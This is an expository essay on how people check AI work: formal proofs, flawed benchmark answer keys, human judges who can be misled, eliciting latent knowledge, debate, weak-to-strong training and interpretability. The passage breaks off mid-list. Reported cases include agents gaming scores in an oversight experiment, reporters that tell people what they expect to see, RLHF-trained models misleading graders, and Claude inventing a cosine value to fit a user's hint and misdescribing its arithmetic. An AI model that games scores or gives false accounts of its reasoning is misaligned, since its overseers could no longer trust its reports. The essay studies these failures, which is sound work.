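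OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A and C can both be true, since a fluid might stay smooth when left alone but break down when pushed in the right way. OpenAI's proof solved the prize problem as Fefferman had set it, but did not settle what happens without a force.

The word "smooth" was just as important. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced blowups with forces that were not smooth enough for the prize. A reader who missed the smoothness condition in the formal statement could not have distinguished OpenAI's result from a much weaker one.

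*Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI took the formal statement of the prize problem from DeepMind's collection and changed only its notation and technical packaging. The people who wrote the statement did so before the proof existed, so they could not have shaped it to fit the proof. The statement could still be wrong, since many others needed correcting.

To win the Yang–Mills prize, mathematicians must prove two things. The first is that a certain kind of quantum theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as rigorous mathematics in four dimensions. The second is that this theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof established existence. Winning the prize still requires proving the mass gap, as Antipov (2026) explains to Russian readers in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

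Even the claim that a theory exists needs careful wording. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had already proved in Lean that a four-dimensional theory of particles that never interact satisfies a standard list of axioms. Proving only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms would have shown nothing new, so the formal statement also had to specify that the theory was Yang–Mills theory.

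Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee to examine OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. The committee spent its time on the definitions and problem statements, because a computer had already checked that the proof was valid. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

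Washburn (2025), a newcomer to the Lean forum, had claimed much more. *New Member* presented 9,250 lines of Lean, with no "sorry" and no added axioms, ending in a theorem named "yang_mills_existence_and_mass_gap". But a Lean theorem can be given any name. What this one proves depends on definitions such as "is_pure_su3_ym", and the work rested on a framework that Washburn had developed himself. More than a year later, the mass gap was still considered unproved.

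### Smith and the rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Brian Cantwell Smith used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to argue that proving a program correct shows less than people think.

Programmers, he argued, work from a model that includes only part of the world, and they write the specification in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification, so it relates one description to another. But the program acts in the world itself, and no proof covers the relation between the world and the model. At Thule, nobody had thought to include the moon in the model, and proving that the software met its specification would not have corrected that omission.

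Pure mathematics seems to be an exception. Fermat's Last Theorem is about numbers, so its definitions can't overlook a physical object such as the moon. If two people define "prime" differently, they can prove that their definitions are equivalent, but nobody can prove that a radar specification matches the sky. DeepMind's collection applies this idea through 2,144 test statements, most of them with proofs, which check that its definitions behave as mathematicians expect.

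But such proofs connect one formal definition to another, and at some point a person has to recognise a definition as the one they had in mind. For whole numbers this is easy. For Yang–Mills theory it took a committee of experts, and for problem 124 it may be impossible, because Erdős can no longer say which version he meant. Smith's gap therefore remains in mathematics, where it separates formal definitions from people's intentions rather than from the world, though mathematicians can usually narrow it much further than engineers can.

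Lean can check a theorem's proof but not whether the theorem describes the real world, so people who apply it must judge that themselves. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real fluids consist of molecules. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so OpenAI describes a blowup as a point where the equations fail as a model. The theorem would be false of water even though it is true of the equations. Similarly, *Formalization of QFT?*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, objects that the theories Douglas, Hoback and colleagues hoped to formalise don't correspond to any fundamental theory of the real world.

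### Knowing a theorem without following its proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A person can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable, much as belief in a measurement rests on evidence about the instrument.

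Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives them proofs, but later he only announces results, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, though people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon.

The comparison is weaker for Lean, because every step must be written out and anyone can inspect any step they doubt. But nobody can survey all 1.2 million lines, so confidence in the whole still depends on evidence about kernels and hardware.

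Tyler Burge disagreed with Tymoczko about what follows from this. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he argued that someone can know a theorem a priori (without experience as part of the justification) even if they learned it from a computer. On his view, seeing the screen only gives them access to the claim, as seeing a printed page gives a reader access to an argument. He held that intelligible messages normally come from a rational source, so people are entitled to accept one that is presented as true unless they have a reason to doubt it.

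The entitlement is weak in practice because people often have a reason for doubt. Buzzard had one when he saw the announcement about problem 124, since he knew that formal statements are often wrong. The theorist Henry Yuen was in a better position when OpenAI solved a problem he had worked on for years. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the proof was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version. He was relying on a report of a check, but he knew exactly what the open problem was. Tymoczko would say that Yuen's belief rested on experience and Burge might say that it need not, but both would expect him to understand the claim.

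Someone who can't read Lean could learn from the kernel that a line of code expresses a truth without knowing what that truth is. Even a reader who understands the statement may not know why it holds. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" the benchmark's first solutions. One of these concerns networks in which every part with n points can be coloured with two colours, so that linked points differ, after removing at most f(n) of its links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network might need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that for some f that grows without limit, three colours are always enough. The formal theorem does not identify f, so someone who read only the checked statement would not learn that the argument appears to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n.

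## What happens when graders misunderstand a task or cannot do it themselves?

Because Thomas Bloom knew the literature, he could tell which version of problem 124 an AI system had proved. Most answers from AI systems get a simpler check, in which a program compares them with an answer key or a person reads them and decides whether they look right. But whoever wrote the key may have misunderstood the task, and the person judging the answers may be unable to do it.

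### A boat with three seats

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave puzzles to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Newspapers took the paper as evidence that AI systems cannot really reason. In one puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which can't cross empty. No actor may be with another agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. A model had to list who was in the boat on each trip, and a program simulated the trips to check them.

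The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups. As the number of pairs rose, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The researchers found a similar "accuracy collapse" in three other puzzles and concluded that the models lacked general reasoning ability.

However, six pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the rule for N pairs and k seats. The puzzle has a solution if k is at least 4, or if

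N ≤ 2k − 1.

With a three-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs. The graders could have found this out with a computer search. In a six-pair puzzle, the twelve people and the boat can each be on either bank, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, and a computer can try every legal trip from every arrangement almost instantly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports a check that reached the same limit.

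The crossing was impossible with six or more pairs, so every model was bound to score zero on those puzzles, however well or badly it could plan. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and those zeros are no evidence about planning. A reply that correctly explained why the crossing was impossible would have received the same zero as a nonsensical one.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, writes that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but quotes no model's reply to River Crossing. The only reply Lawsen quotes is to another puzzle and comes from a social media post. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also criticises Apple's researchers for setting an impossible puzzle and for apparently not reading what the models wrote, but it doesn't report what the models wrote about River Crossing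 with six pairs either.

It is quite possible that some models noticed the crossing was impossible, but nobody in this exchange showed that they did, and the published results can't settle it. Shojaee and colleagues kept only replies in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have excluded replies that simply called the crossing impossible before they counted anything.

### What was left of the collapse

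In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs can cross in a two-seat boat in only 11 trips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in another puzzle but usually went wrong in this one after about four.

This is a fair reply. A solution exists for three pairs, so a model that doesn't find one has failed, though it is less clear at what. According to *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, models do much better on the same three-pair puzzle when the question uses one of its traditional names, such as "jealous husbands". Some gave the right list after their written reasoning had failed to reach it, which suggests that they remembered a published solution.

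Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on crossings that have a solution, with ten attempts at each. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which sounds like a triumph. But four seats make the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, so no rule can be broken. For N pairs this takes

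2N − 3

trips, or 197 for 100 pairs. With three seats, two whole pairs don't fit, and the solver has to split people up safely. The model had most trouble with four and five pairs in the three-seat boat. So the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, and neither a failure at six nor a success at 100 showed what people took it to show.

The two sides also disagreed about the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers had asked for the moves themselves, and the models they tested typically made a mistake about 40 moves into the 255 needed for eight discs, long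 before running out of space. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, and their model still failed at about eight discs.

Lawsen's test shows that a model can state the method, and Apple's shows that it can't reliably carry the method out by hand. Both findings can be right, because the graders had different specifications in mind when they used the word "reasoning".

### How newer models treat impossible problems

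These results are about models from early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable on River Crossing as it got harder, while four other models often failed. But the paper doesn't give the number of pairs and seats at each level. It also counts any reply without a complete solution as a "collapse", so a model that correctly called a crossing impossible would again be marked as failing.

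Old failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three leading models solved none of 200 Snowflake puzzles, a variant of sudoku, in April 2026. In October their successors solved nearly all of the hard Snowflake puzzles they tried, although these came from a different version of the puzzle generator.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) offers a better test of this question, using 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has a solution, and the other is identical except for one fact that makes it impossible. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The left end of the beam should lift by 3.49 millimetres, but in the impossible version a gauge there shows it moving down by 2.84 millimetres. Yang and Wang avoided Apple's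 mistake by requiring two independent methods of calculation to agree on every answer to one part in a million.

The models got no warning that some problems might be flawed, but they had to end every reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only seven, although it solved 19 of a separate set of 25 sound problems. GPT-5.5 solved only 16 of the sound problems but rejected 28 of the impossible ones. Solving problems and rejecting flawed ones are therefore somewhat different skills.

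The sound versions were essential for interpreting rejections. One model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected ten of the impossible problems, which would look moderately good by itself, but it also rejected 14 of the sound ones. Its stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Three other recent models together missed 12 impossible problems in 90 attempts. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem, and still ended with "solved". For the beam problem, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem and then ignored the reading. An engineer who read the whole reply would have learned about the inconsistency, but a program that read only the last line would have missed it.

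Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and prompting them to explain any defect. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones. So a grader who wants to know what a model detected has to include a place for that in the answer format, and the wording of the options also affects the result.

River Crossing may be a harder case than the beam, because no part of the puzzle contradicts another and the solver has to work out that no sequence of trips succeeds. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models spotted explicit contradictions much more often than missing information.

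### Tests that reject correct work

Apple's mistake was unusually clear because it can be proved mathematically. In ordinary software, a wrong standard can go unnoticed for longer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Human engineers screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

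In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. About 36% had tests that required particular details in how the solution was written, and about 19% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. In one case the tests called a new function named "get_annotation". A programmer who had only the description could fix the problem correctly and still fail, because the description didn't give the function's name.

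The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which it chose because models had failed them, but it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. These problems affect how to read high scores as well as low ones. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. If a model passes a test that requires a name the task doesn't state, the most likely explanation may be that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

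Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem with written answers. Experts from many fields contributed its 2,500 difficult questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked a sample of the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and it is probably neither a gas nor chemically noble.

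A 2026 audit called *HLE-Verified* went through the whole exam. The auditors accepted 641 questions as they stood, revised 1,170, and left 689 as uncertain. Yang and Wang cite this audit, which revised almost half of the questions, as a reason for verifying their own answers so carefully. (A revision doesn't always mean that the final answer was wrong, since the auditors also corrected wording and explanations.)

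The exam's organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, which helps to explain the errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 50 of them, and models can correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed. So about 21% of the remaining questions (50 of 240) are faulty, up from 5%. Reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but FutureHouse noted that reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if it would take more than five minutes.

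As models improve, a growing share of the answers marked wrong on any test will be ones where the answer key is wrong. Someone who knows the subject has to check the questions to find out which ones these are.

### Judges who can be misled

When there is no answer key, people have to judge for themselves. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well people with relevant expertise notice when an AI system's judgement is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pace. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each.

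The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. After they removed unfair cases, 26 planted errors remained. The altered score was too harsh in 17 and too generous in nine. The researchers told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had changed some of its scores.

The experts' detection score was 0.77, meaning that, given a planted error and a sound score chosen at random, they would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The experts clearly did better than blind acceptance, but a good deal still went undetected. The errors were also relatively easy to detect, because they were large and the researchers had left out any that required knowledge from outside the video. An expert would probably do worse with a subtle mistake about an unfamiliar subject.

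People who know less about a subject tend to rely on other signs of quality. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from people who had put a question to two AI search systems and chosen the better answer. People preferred longer answers and answers with more references. References that did not support the claim beside them raised an answer's chances almost as much as references that did. People who ask a search engine a question usually don't know the answer, and following every reference takes time, so their votes partly measure how well supported an answer looks.

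A model trained to win graders' approval might learn to make wrong answers convincing. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on feedback meant to reflect human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After training, people approved of wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the text questions and 18 for the programming problems, although the models had become no better at either task.

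Many people have cited these figures, but they are now in doubt. In 2025 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code and found bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect disappeared. The worry is still reasonable, since training rewards whatever the judges approve of, but the 2024 study is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading.

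Judges who know a job well can see differences that standard tests miss. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI staff gave six models tasks from their own work and marked the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so using a model as the judge could have given a very different result.

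Epoch's staff could grade this way because they do the work themselves and know which findings matter, so they can't extend the method to tasks that none of them can do.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine a diamond in a vault with a camera. The vault has many locks, doors and robot arms, and is too complicated for a person to operate. An AI system can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. A computer searches through possible sequences, and people choose one whose predicted video looks good.

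Suppose that in one sequence a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, so the video looks perfect. To predict the video accurately, the AI system may have had to work out what the thief would do. If so, something inside the system represents the fact that the diamond is gone, and people would like to learn this by asking the system, "Is the diamond still there?"

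People train an extra part, called a reporter, to answer questions in words using the system's internal state. They label some cases themselves and train the reporter to give the same answers. This training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator gives the answer that the system's internal state implies, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

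| What happens | Camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves a photograph | diamond | yes | no | yes |

If people train the reporter only on cases like those in the top two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly. Much as with multiplication and nultiplication, people can't tell the two apart with any amount of such data, and the reporters differ in the cases where people most need the truth.

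Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because training then favours the reporter that reproduces them. Suppose that people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong because a photograph misleads them. The direct translator matches 9,980 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000.

Training might find the direct translator before the simulator if the translator is simpler. It could be simpler because it only has to read off what the system already represents, while the simulator needs a model of a person. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that the system's picture of the world could be so unlike ours that translating it is harder than modelling a person. People could also add cameras and sensors, or use other AI systems to help them label difficult cases, but for each improvement one can imagine tampering just beyond what they could then detect.

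These are deliberately worst cases. They show that the training method doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. The centre offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and rewarded 32 of the 197 proposals it received, but it considered none of them a full solution.

In this example, the people in charge still need some cases in which they know where the diamond is, and they need to know which cases those are. They could then leave out the 20 mistaken labels and at least stop rewarding the wrong answer. But if they are fooled without suspecting it, they can't tell which labels to leave out.

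### Letting two systems argue

Researchers have looked for ways to help judges who know less than the system they are judging. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model chooses between them. Drawing on interactive proofs, researchers hope that following an argument and having its flaws pointed out is easier than finding the answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 could judge factual claims about the disease. They first either read a debate between two AI systems or consulted a single one that argued for one side. Debate made their judgements about 10% more accurate overall, but it helped sceptics less than people with mainstream views, improving sceptics' accuracy by about 5%. The judges' existing beliefs therefore affected how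 much they gained from debate.

One debater can also be stronger than the other. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues set stronger models against weaker ones in several games that represent supervision. They measured strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point disadvantage means an expected score of about one in eleven. With that disadvantage, the weaker model won 52% of debates when it argued for the truth, but it succeeded only 10% of the time in a game about finding a hidden flaw in code. Being right evidently helped in the debates, but a judge who sides with the truth only 52% of the time is unreliable.

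A dishonest debater can also win by making the argument too complicated. When Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano studied debates between people in 2020, they found that a debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that the honest opponent could not locate. The opponent knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not show the judge why. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy in which one system splits a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how probable each is. The paper proves that an honest system can then win without far more computing power, so long as the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. The theorem concerns idealised debaters, so experiments are still needed to test whether real arguments meet this condition.

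Even if the honest side wins every debate, the judge has to understand the question and be able to assess the small step on which the dispute ends. If the judge can't tell whether a quotation supports a claim, hearing two systems disagree about it won't help.

### Help from a critic

A critic model points out possible mistakes in an answer for a person to judge. Judging them is easier than finding them, but the person must still be able to tell real mistakes from invented ones. A critic that OpenAI tested on computer code in 2024 caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist.

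The teaching experts in the Dong and colleagues study had this kind of help. Where nobody had altered the AI's scores, seeing its comments reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. Part of this modest apparent benefit may come from how the researchers measured error, because the person who settled the reference scores had read the AI's comments as well as the experts' scores. If the comments influenced both that person and the experts, the experts' scores would have moved closer to the reference scores even where the comments were wrong.

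What the critic shows also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind, studied people checking factual claims with an AI assistant. When the assistant gave its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, people relied on it too much. When it gave only search results and quotations, they were better at trusting it when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong. To judge that evidence themselves, they didn't need to know the answer, but they did have to recognise what would count as evidence for it.

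### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers could also train a strong model on a weaker judge's labels and hope that it outperforms the judge. This can work because a strong model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task people want. The model may also avoid copying the judge's mistakes if those mistakes follow no pattern it can easily learn.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced a measure of success in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They compared the student's accuracy with that of its weak teacher and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels:

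performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 81%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points in the gap, or 70%.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do this. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and the AI agents recovered 97%. But the agents' best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its own production models. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In one set of maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the teacher. In a coding task, another ran the programs to see which ones passed the tests. The researchers could tell this was cheating because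 they knew what the score was meant to measure.

The researchers also had all the correct labels, which they needed to calculate the ceiling and the share of the gap that a student had recovered. The debate experiments depend on known answers too. Researchers give a judge less information than they have themselves, then check the judge's answers against the correct ones. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but success on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions where even the researchers would be fooled.

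A weak teacher's mistakes can also be systematic. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. When models share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, just as it would be for two calculators with the same design fault.

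Another approach uses no teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model label examples itself, searched for the set of labels that was most consistent according to the model, and trained it on those. This worked about as well as training on correct labels for checking school mathematics and spotting common misconceptions. The researchers then tried an arbitrary standard that rated poems higher if they mentioned the sun. The method could not discover this standard, because it relied on what the model had already learned about poems, which did not include the researchers' rule.

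## Does a right answer, or a look inside, show how an AI model got there?

A grader with a sound answer key can confirm that a model's answers are right without learning how the model found them. That matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model for questions the key doesn't cover. People can ask a language model how it worked out an answer. Researchers with access to the network can also read and change its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

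### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other deals only with the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

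When someone asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the column method taught in schools. It is a correct way to add the two numbers, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the network. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance.

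An observer can't use right answers to tell the two methods apart. The parallel method gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it, so a model with good estimates would match the column method every time. With a worse estimate, the last digit would still be right, but the answer would be off by a multiple of ten. Someone who forgets to carry also gets an answer off by ten, but it is always too low, while a bad estimate can err in either direction. An observer could therefore learn more about the method from a set of mistakes than from a perfect score.

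In a more worrying example from the same research, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model could not work out the cosine. It wrote down a value of about 0.8, apparently because five times 0.8 is 4, and presented this as a step towards the answer.

Anthropic's researchers traced the addition by replacing part of the network with a more readable approximation made of "features", which are patterns of activity that people can try to label. They plotted how active each feature was for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to the size of the answer makes a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits makes a regular grid of dots. The researchers also changed some features to see whether the output changed as they expected. They could do all this without the model explaining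 itself, but they had to know enough arithmetic to recognise that a grid of dots marked sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Even on short prompts, their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Networks that add by turning a dial

Researchers had already found a much smaller network that added in an unexpected way. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of a network they had trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours.

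An ordinary clock shows the method with easier numbers. Each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and five hours later means another 150 degrees. The network works with sines and cosines of the angles, which it combines as in school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

Adding 270 and 150 degrees gives an angle with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87. That angle is 60 degrees, or two o'clock, which is the right answer. The network gives every possible answer a score that is highest when its angle matches the combined angle. It does this on several dials at once, each turning at a different speed, and adds up the scores.

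Nobody had designed this method or could have identified it from correct answers alone. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some similar networks average the two positions on the dial instead of combining them with the formulas above. So finding a dial inside a network is not enough to tell which algorithm the network uses.

Language models seem to have dials too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a straight scale for size with positions on several dials. One of the dials has ten positions, so on that dial 6 and 9 add up to 5. The last-digit path in Claude might therefore be a similar mechanism described differently, although the two groups studied different models and used different methods.

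*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that a small network that adds multi-digit whole numbers was fully verified. The researchers then put this network inside a larger untrained one, trained the combined network to add and subtract, and found that it reused much of the adding circuit for both tasks. It helped that they knew exactly what the small network was for, since nobody has a comparable specification for everything Claude does.

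### A circuit for "same or different"

Someone who says that a network adds with dials is claiming that it implements a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction tries to define what implementing an algorithm means. It maps a detailed system to a simpler algorithm so that interventions on the two have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this into an account of implementation, in the spirit of Chalmers's requirement that a system's parts respond to one another as the algorithm specifies.

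Their main example comes from animal psychology. An animal or a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to indicate whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The right answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. It is "no" if one pair is two diamonds and the other is a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it.

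A simple circuit solves the problem. Its inputs A₁ to A₄ are each 0 or 1, and it has three further variables:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise;
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise;
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small neural network, with weights chosen by hand, that solves the same problem. It has four input units, two middle rows of four units each, and one output unit. In the first middle row, two units compare the first pair of inputs. One holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or 0 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Both are 0 if the inputs match. The other two units compare the second pair in the same way.

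Write u for the difference between the inputs in the first pair and v for the difference in the second. The rest of the network works out

y = max(0, |u − v| − 0.99(u + v)).

If both pairs match or both differ, y is 0. If only one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Subtracting 0.99 instead of 1 leaves the 0.01 that separates "no" from "yes".

In the mapping from network to circuit, B₁ corresponds to the two units that compare the first pair, and its value is 1 when those units are equal. B₂ corresponds to the two units for the second pair. C corresponds to the output, with y = 0 meaning "yes". The second middle row doesn't correspond to anything in the circuit.

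To test the mapping, a researcher can swap values between runs:

1. Give the circuit and the network the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't. The circuit gives C = 0 and the network gives y = 0.01, so both answer "no".
2. Give both of them another set of inputs that starts with 0, 1. Record the value of B₁, which is 0, and the values of the two corresponding units, which are 0 and 1.
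3. Give both of them 1, 1, 1, 0 again, but overwrite B₁ and the two units with the recorded values.
4. In the circuit, B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so C = 1. In the network, u and v are now both 1, so y = 0. Both answer "yes".

"Yes" is the wrong answer for 1, 1, 1, 0. The swap supports the mapping because the network goes wrong just as the circuit does. In general, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change,

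translation of (the network's run with the change) = the circuit's run with the translated change.

Networks that learn from examples are rarely so tidy. When Geiger and others looked for the circuit in a trained network, they could not find separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂, and found the variables only after rotating the space of activations. Similarly, neither the northward nor the eastward distance alone gives a walker's progress to the north-east, but you can read it off a map turned by 45 degrees.

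Permitting such translations gives the researcher some freedom. Geiger and colleagues show this with another circuit for the same task, called the shortcut circuit here. One part, D₁, checks whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D₂. Nothing in the shortcut circuit checks the second pair separately, but the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A researcher can therefore define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" and translate the shortcut circuit into the original one. Some of the translated interventions are elaborate. To set B₁ to 1, for example, the researcher has to fix D₁ at 1 and rewire D₂ to compare only the last two inputs. Many people would say that the shortcut circuit doesn't really use the original circuit's method, even though it does under the definition.

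### A network that implements every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom is nearly unlimited if researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated. A network that solves a task then implements any algorithm that also solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This holds for texts and digital images.
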